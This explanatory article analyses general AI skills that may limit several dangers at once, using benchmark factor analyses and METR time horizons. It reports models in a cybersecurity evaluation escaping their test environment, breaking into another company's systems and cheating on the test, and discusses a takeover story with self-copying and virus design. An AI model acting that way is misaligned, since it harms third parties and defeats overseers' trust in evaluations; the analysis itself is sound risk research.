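# General AI skills that several dangers depend on at once

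## What does it mean for one skill to hold back several dangers at once?

A shared bottleneck is a general skill whose weakness keeps AI systems from succeeding at dangerous tasks in several fields at once. Breaking into a computer network, making a biological weapon, defrauding thousands of people and spreading software that copies itself call for different kinds of expert knowledge, but they all require a person or AI system to finish a long job, recover from mistakes, operate computers, find missing knowledge, act in the physical world and pay for things. If AI systems had nearly everything else these tasks require, progress in the one general skill they lacked could raise several risks together.

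### Agents, hazard domains and two routes to harm

An agent is an AI model set up to take many actions in a row with tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. A common measure of agents' ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the hours a skilled person would need.

A hazard domain is a field in which AI could contribute to severe harm, and lists of these domains differ. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a European Union code that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at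 Georgetown University, providers must always assess these four risks and must also look for others. Large-scale fraud, self-replication and runaway AI research are further hazard domains, though the Code lists self-replication and self-improvement as possible sources of loss of control.

The same Code lists fourteen model capabilities that might create such risks. Some are specific to one domain, such as offensive cyber capability, but several are general: operating autonomously, learning new tasks, planning over long horizons, using tools (including ordinary computer interfaces) and controlling physical systems. The list has no separate entries for obtaining money or repairing one's own errors. It also doesn't link general abilities to the particular harms each would contribute to, and the idea of a shared bottleneck is about that link.

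If a model lacks a general skill, that can limit both misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system, and loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the wishes of those responsible for it. A model can be obedient and still dangerous, or disobedient but harmless, as Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But both kinds of harm can require the same skills. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had not intended the attack, but a criminal could have used the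 same skills.

### Bottlenecks and substitutes

A bottleneck is the missing or weakest requirement that keeps a task from succeeding when the other requirements are in place. Musheno explains the idea with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, access and personnel, and AI can supply some of what is missing. A state or a criminal organisation already has much of this, while a novice has very little. The bottleneck therefore depends on the actor as well as the task, and the same AI model can create very different levels of risk depending on who uses it.

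Different dangers can also have different bottlenecks. In CSIS's examples, a propagandist with an AI model may still lack a trusted audience, someone trying to make a virus may lack the biological materials, and a country seeking nuclear weapons may lack centrifuges and fissile material. No single AI skill provides all of these. Musheno concludes that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains, which is a fair warning against assuming that any general improvement raises every risk.

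A substitute is another way to meet a requirement. For example, if an AI system cannot operate a website through the screen and mouse, its user might hire a person to do the clicking, or use a programming interface, which lets programs exchange data directly. A cross-domain jump is a rise in risk across several hazard domains that happens too quickly for defences to adapt.

### Three tasks that need the same skill

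A small example with invented numbers shows when one skill would matter to several tasks. Suppose that three dangerous tasks each need a general skill, *g*, and two skills of their own. Every skill has a score between 0 and 1. The two other skills are 0.9 and 0.9 for task A, 0.9 and 0.8 for task B, and 0.9 and 0.05 for task C. Now *g* improves from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing else changes. The effect on the chance of success depends on how the skills combine, and the table gives the results for two simple formulas.

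| Task | Other two skills | Success if the skills multiply | Success if the weakest skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.9 | 16% → 65% | 20% → 80% |
| B | 0.9 and 0.8 | 14% → 58% | 20% → 80% |
| C | 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.9% → 3.6% | 5% → 5% |

The product form comes from economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production processes in which a mistake in any one of many tasks can ruin the result. His title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature of the launch. In his model the expected output of a firm with *n* tasks is

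*E*(*y*) = *k*^α · (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ) · *nB*,

where *k* is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. Each *q* is a worker's skill, which Kremer defines as the expected share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruin, or a certain loss of 5% of the value. For a dangerous task that either works or fails, the reading as a probability is the natural one. Without capital and scale, what remains is the product of the skills.

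The result depends on two assumptions. Different workers' mistakes are independent, and quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good chef. Under these assumptions, the value of a small improvement in one skill is proportional to the product of all the others. For *g*, that product is 0.81 in task A, 0.72 in task B and 0.045 in task C. Kremer found the same pattern among firms: those with excellent workers in every other position gain most from an excellent worker in the last one, and bid the most for that worker. Applied to AI, this pattern implies that actors who already have the rest of what they need gain most from a new general skill.

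The ban on replacing quality with quantity doesn't fit some dangers well. All three tasks in the example become four times as likely to succeed, including task C, and a fourfold rise from a tiny base matters if the attempt is easy to repeat. Over twenty independent tries, the chance of at least one success at task C rises from about 17% to about 52%. Fraudulent messages are close to this case, since the sender loses almost nothing when one fails. Repetition doesn't help a person who lacks the materials for a weapon, because every try fails for the same reason.

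The weakest-skill model is the extreme version of an idea that economists apply to complementary inputs, which are inputs that need each other. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, describes how a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially when the inputs are complementary. If the weakest skill alone decides the outcome, improving the other skills has no effect, which is why task C does not change. Small imperfections also don't accumulate in this model. A task with ten requirements, each at 0.9, succeeds 90% of the time in the weakest-skill model but only 35% of the time in the product model. Once *g* passes 0.8, task B stops improving because another of its skills becomes the limit.

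Neither formula is a measurement. The product seems closer to the truth for long digital jobs in which many separate steps can each go wrong, and the weakest-skill model seems closer for tasks with a hard barrier, such as a material that the actor cannot get. Real systems can also do better than the product, since people can arrange skills so that one covers for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, says that several moderate abilities may support effective action within a suitable workflow, and that not every harmful outcome takes broad excellence. It also cautions that a strong result on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan, use tools, adapt or carry a plan through, which matters for anyone who wants to replace the invented scores with real ones.

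### Four conditions for a cross-domain jump

One improving skill leads to a cross-domain jump only if four conditions hold together:

1. Dangerous tasks in several hazard domains need the skill.
2. The skill is the weakest requirement in each of those tasks.
3. No cheap substitute for the skill exists.
4. The skill arrives faster than defences adapt.

Needing a common skill is the easiest condition to satisfy, but it shows little on its own. For example, task C needs *g* as much as task A does but hardly benefits when *g* improves.

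Improving a task's weakest skill can greatly raise the chance of success, but only if the other requirements are in place. If the two other skills are both at 0.5, raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.8 increases success in the product model only from 5% to 20%. Whether a skill is a shared bottleneck therefore also depends on the tasks' other requirements and on the actor. The same weapons project might resemble task A for a well-equipped laboratory and task C for a novice.

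When substitutes exist, *g* is the score of the best option the actor can get, whether that is an AI system, a hired helper or conventional software. If a criminal group can already hire people who perform at 0.8, an AI system that improves from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't raise the chance that one operation succeeds, though it may make operations cheaper and so more numerous. The word "cheap" matters in the condition because a substitute that only a government can afford leaves the bottleneck in place for everyone else.

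The difference between a jump and an ordinary rise in risk is speed. The EU *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists "high velocity" as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk, meaning that the risk can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations". Defenders can respond by making any of the requirements harder to meet. Suppose that while *g* rises to 0.8, they push one of task A's other scores down from 0.9 to 0.2, say by closing off access or screening purchases. Success at task A then ends at 14%, slightly below where it began. The same AI progress can also help defenders. According to CSIS, after the break-in at Hugging Face the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

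The Code has a separate entry for risks that compound or cascade, in which one harm triggers others. Harms that share a bottleneck, by contrast, have a common cause and need not affect each other. This changes how one should combine their probabilities.

### Can gradual progress complete a dangerous set suddenly?

None of the four conditions requires *g* to jump suddenly. Suppose *g* rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over twelve months, and a task becomes a practical danger once attempts at it succeed half the time. In the product model, task A crosses that line in the ninth month and task B in the tenth, about six or seven weeks apart, with no change in how fast *g* is rising.

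An informal argument that circulated online in early 2026 generalises this thought. It defends a story in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI called Sable gains the abilities to copy itself out of its developer's computers, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research, then uses them together to defeat humanity. Critics including the philosopher Will MacAskill had objected that AI has so far improved gradually, so such abilities are unlikely to arrive suddenly. The reply is that this objection confuses an AI's competence with the outcome people care about, which is whether it can reliably outwit us. Competence can rise gradually while that outcome changes within a short time. If several dangerous abilities each arrive this suddenly, an AI will gain the last of them with little warning.

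The argument relies on comparisons with coding assistants and chess programs. Coding assistants went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to automating much of software development in November 2025, through ordinary successive model versions. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for forty years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. These chess figures are not quite consistent, because under the standard Elo formula, going from an expected score of 90% to 10% takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at that pace. Expected scores still change quickly when opponents are closely matched, but how quickly depends on the contest, and the argument includes no such scale for persuasion or virus design.

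Its author grants that the abilities might not arrive at around the same time or in the same model, and that people could then study them one by one. But the author doubts that a delay in one ability would help much, since the others would have had longer to mature by then. The product model supports this. The rise in *g* takes a task to 20% when the other two skills are at 0.5, and to 65% when they are at 0.9. A delay also gives defenders time, and the author's answer to this is weaker, namely that it is unclear what people would do if they knew AI systems were becoming, for example, superhumanly persuasive. Two further worries make staggered arrival less reassuring. People may be failing to track some dangerous abilities at all, and a system that is good at AI research could fix its own weaknesses in other areas. The author also concedes that MacAskill allows for very fast change, over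 months to years, so the two may disagree less than it first appears.

Much of the dispute is about what "sudden" means. *Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?*, an older essay, separates discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, which people often confuse. A cross-domain jump needs only the fast kind. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior* offers a sceptical explanation of apparent leaps, using the example of a ten-digit answer. As the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly, the chance of getting all ten right seems to rise suddenly. By the product formula, it is 11% when each digit is right 80% of the time, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%. Someone who counts correct digits sees steady improvement throughout. That is a good reason to measure component skills, but it is less reassuring about harm, because for many dangerous tasks only the complete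 answer counts.

The book's defenders don't need AI abilities to arrive suddenly either. On the companion website If Anyone Builds It, *What if AI is developed only slowly* describes the forecast as being about endpoints, not pathways. The dangerous point could come in six months, or the field could stall for years, and the article predicts catastrophe in both cases. Showing that abilities will arrive slowly would therefore not refute that larger claim, though it would remove the case for a cross-domain jump.

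A more damaging objection is that AI may have no single overall intelligence. The argument treats all four of Sable's abilities as strongly correlated with such a quantity, and *There Is No IQ for AI* disputes that it exists. The paper is mainly aimed at optimists. It says that people at leading AI companies imagine a rising "AI IQ" that passes recognisable thresholds and sets off warning shots in time for the world to coordinate. Without a common variable, both this reassuring story and the alarming one lose their basis. Whether test scores show such a variable is a statistical question, but a shared bottleneck can exist either way, because several tasks can depend on the same missing skill even if every other ability develops independently.

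## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

AI abilities mostly rise together. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and in several recent analyses a single dimension accounts for between half and four fifths of the differences in their scores. Part of this pattern exists only because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Skill at agentic work (long tasks with tools) also varies partly independently of other abilities. Even if a single dimension explained all the differences in scores, dangerous abilities could still arrive at different times, because some tasks can require much more general ability than others.

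### How to extract a common factor

Researchers start with a table in which each row is a model, each column is a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) and each cell is a score. They rescale the columns to have the same average and spread, then calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. Principal component analysis finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If all its weights are positive and this one sum captures most of the variation, it is a common factor.

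The share it captures depends on how closely the tests agree. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*K* − 1) · *r*) / *K*.

For twelve tests, the first component would account for 8% of the variance if the tests were unrelated and 81% if *r* were 0.79. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79, using scores from 96 model configurations (each a single model at one reasoning setting). The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The figure for human test scores is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

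*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It used factor analysis, a related method meant to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. But both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of one testing company, Artificial Analysis, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

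Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how different tests rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method list 15 benchmarks and give the two medians in reverse order, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as a second mathematics test would. Some pairs of tests had as few as five models in common, so the figures are rough.

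### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few models take every test, and developers stop running old tests once they become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing models and tests on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. Because some models have been scored on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can compare models that were never scored on the same one. The units are arbitrary.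 Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A benchmark's slope affects how sudden a general improvement looks on it. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For simplicity, they used a single number for each model's capabilities, though they acknowledge that no single number can capture them cleanly. This worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, and the capability estimates closely tracked the same models' time horizons. However, the researchers had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark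 pairs. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, so a low index doesn't rule out danger in one domain.

### Newer models beat older ones at almost everything

AI models' scores on different tests rise together partly because newer models tend to do better on all of them. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies across a whole school because both grow with age, but most of that correlation disappears among children of the same age. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), estimated capability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Almost any test would rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so a table that includes both will show a strong common factor even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths.

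Zhu and Krakauer both tried to remove this trend by estimating the typical score on each test for a given release date, then analysing how far each model scored above or below it. In a three-factor version of Zhu's analysis, the largest factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true drop could be zero or twice the estimate. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five tests, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

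A large common factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same date. Size could also explain it, since large and small models released together differ on nearly everything. Zhu also adjusted for training compute on the 58 models with known figures, and this didn't weaken the factor further. The adjustment for date also removes some real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods, which may be what improves many abilities together.

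Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened over time. On four older tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that models started to specialise. But four models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Zhu's 79.4% also counts against a lasting decline, because it comes from a July 2026 snapshot, well into the period of reasoning models, although Zhu used different tests and a wider mix of models.

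Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most pairs of tests correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, once he removes the common factor (the first component). This average is largely an artefact, because when five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, what remains of each model's scores must roughly cancel out, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics stays linked to hard science questions, and school arithmetic to coding.

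### "Claudiness" and agentic skill

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the variation left in Epoch's data after removing the first component, which captures only about half of the variance. Epoch's tests cover more ground than the leaderboard's, including video, games and computer use, and Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates. Either difference could explain the lower share.

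The second component has positive weights on tests of simulated office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. Its weights are negative on video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of a research mathematics test. The five models that score highest on it are versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are from OpenAI, which is why Epoch's author called the component "Claudiness".

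The component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it is weak evidence on its own, but other results support it for coding. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test with images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent models kept the advantage in software, while the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index. A developer's specialisation can therefore last for several generations of models in one area and fade in another.

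Zhu tested whether agentic work is a separate ability, using four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use, and found that the four did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu predicted a model's score on one of them from its other eleven scores, three factors did slightly better than a simple average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. This advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods. The three factors also did better on most of the other eight tests, so a single average leaves out more than agentic skill.

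Epoch's article offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all kinds of tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, though the article treats Claudiness as mild evidence for the contingent one.

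Whether the link between AI abilities is deep or contingent matters for risk. If it is deep, a company that trains a model to do office work also improves the model's ability in virology. If it is contingent, the training might improve only the model's agentic skill. That could still raise several risks together if they were all limited by agentic skill.

### Time horizons in different domains

Correlations show whether the same models lead in different fields, but not how far each field has advanced. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, compared levels and growth rates in July 2025. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the researchers estimated 50% time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. The results are now a historical measurement:

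| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Self-driving | Different method, not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At four months per doubling, computer use would need about 23 months to reach the level that software had already reached, in line with METR's estimate of about two years. Software would have improved another fiftyfold by then, so computer use would still be fifty times behind. Two abilities can therefore keep growing at the same rate and pass the same threshold two years apart. At self-driving's doubling time, a fiftyfold improvement would take more than nine years.

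These estimates are rough because for some benchmarks METR had only an overall score and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use tests, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a fault that specific causes much of the gap, fixing it could close the gap much faster than steady doubling would. METR did not know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate.

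Later measurements don't settle that question. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes similar exponential trends with very different absolute horizons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, but some recent models are at the limit of its test suite. AISI caps the amount of text each model can process, because without the cap success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

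Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The method in its *Domain-specific ECI* scales them all to rise at the general pace, so they can't show which domain is growing faster over the long run. They can reveal a sudden jump in one domain, and Epoch AI used its cybersecurity index to conclude that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

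### What a common factor implies for dangerous thresholds

Suppose that every dangerous task had a difficulty on the ECI scale and that general capability alone decided success. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, models would reach a 50% success rate on two tasks three months apart if the tasks' difficulties differed by 3.5 points, and two years apart if they differed by 28. General capability would be an equally strong common factor in both cases. It would make the order in which models reach the thresholds predictable, but the time between them would depend on the tasks' difficulties, which nobody has measured for most dangerous tasks.

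A common factor is more worrying when progress speeds up, because the time between thresholds shrinks for all of them together. Epoch AI estimates that models without the reasoning method gain 6 points a year, and at that rate the 3.5-point gap would take seven months instead of three. It also found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. A single change in training methods may therefore have brought many thresholds closer together.

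Specialisation changes the dates for only some tasks. If the agentic skill of a developer's models were five points ahead of their general index, the models could do every task limited mainly by agentic skill about four months early, in any hazard domain.

These findings apply only to abilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch added 34 cybersecurity tests for its cyber index because its general index included almost none, and no test measures access to dangerous materials. A strong common factor also makes bottlenecks harder to identify, because when planning, coding and computer use improve together, a model's new success at a complex task doesn't show which of them had been missing. A more direct test is to have a person supply one skill while the AI system does the rest, and see whether the task succeeds.

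## How long a task can AI finish, and which dangers depend on that?

The strongest AI agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but they are much less dependable on the messier work that AI companies do. Some dangers depend more than others on AI being able to finish long tasks. A network intrusion or a self-copying program requires a long chain of actions that build on one another, but a person running a fraud or a weapons project can often split up the work and ask AI for help with one piece at a time.

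### Why longer tasks are harder

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ, which is the earlier product formula with every skill set to the same value. With 32 steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 72%.

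Small gains in accuracy therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks. Its chance of success falls to half after about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and nearly 700 steps at 99.9%. The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and fix its errors, because an error then no longer means the task fails.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive material decays with time:

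chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Since *h* is the only adjustable number, the model also makes a prediction that researchers can check. An agent should reach 80% success on tasks of length *h* · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth.

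### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, and uses estimates for some tasks that it has not timed reliably.

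Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. In symbols,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

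METR's curve has one more adjustable number than Ord's, so the 80% horizon can be any fraction of the 50% horizon. The table compares Ord's prediction with METR's original estimates for three models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that quotes METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR | METR's 80% horizon as a share of its 50% horizon |
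|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 9% |

Ord's model, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, overestimates AI's success on short tasks in all three cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, not a third as the model predicts. The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk per minute were the same for every task, the agent would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

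Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to flatten the curve. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and twenty hours on the other half. Its average success is 50% on tasks of about 3.2 hours and 80% on tasks of about 41 minutes. The second length is 21% of the first, close to the ratio in METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, even though Ord's model holds exactly within each group.

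The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is less certain than it looks. METR gives the model's 50% horizon a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and cautions that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. Both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the estimated 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

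A flat curve also means a higher success rate on very long tasks. According to Ord's model, an agent should succeed 0.4% of the time on a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon. METR's type of curve, drawn through the two estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, gives 23%. The 23% is an extrapolation to tasks of more than 38 hours, but it suggests that a model can often fail at ordinary work and still sometimes complete a very long job.

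In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of unevenness by separating reliability from average success. They examined whether agents get the same result on repeated runs, cope with small changes in conditions, fail predictably and avoid severe errors. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A business that wants to hand over its accounts to an agent needs all four qualities, which is far more than a criminal needs if they can try again after a failure.

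### The latest time horizons

METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, which changed the estimates for older models. The table gives those revised estimates, along with the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so its current values for the first four models differ somewhat from those in the table.

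| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | about 2 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | about 3 to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

The intervals widen because METR ran short of tasks that the best models fail. METR needs such tasks to find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

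Testing AI on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new suite in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He puts the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months.

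That is faster than the long-run trend. In METR's January analysis, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. The 89-day figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since the older task suite gave 109 days for the same period.

Two recent reanalyses support the trend more than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's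 harder tasks had stronger human testers, which might also affect the doubling time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons after GPT-4 was therefore less impressive than it seemed. This doesn't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a one-hour horizon.

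### Results on real research work

AI companies' own records show much lower success than a week-long horizon would imply if it applied to all work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly with the type of work, as agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

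In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's data give task lengths 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also argues that this gap is growing, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

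The OpenAI figures show faster progress at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with METR's trend or a slower one, and it suggests that the length of task agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

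Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such contrived tasks make the results almost uninformative about wider effects. He cites limitations that METR acknowledges: its tasks don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. His conclusion goes too far for dangers that consist largely of software work with a clear goal. But that last limitation matters a great deal for crime, since one mistake can alert a bank or the police.

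The new METR suite includes some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain some of this difference, because it is easier to apply when a computer can check the answer.

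### Long cyberattacks

Among the hazard domains, cybersecurity has the most direct measurements of how long a task AI can finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates 80% time horizons on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

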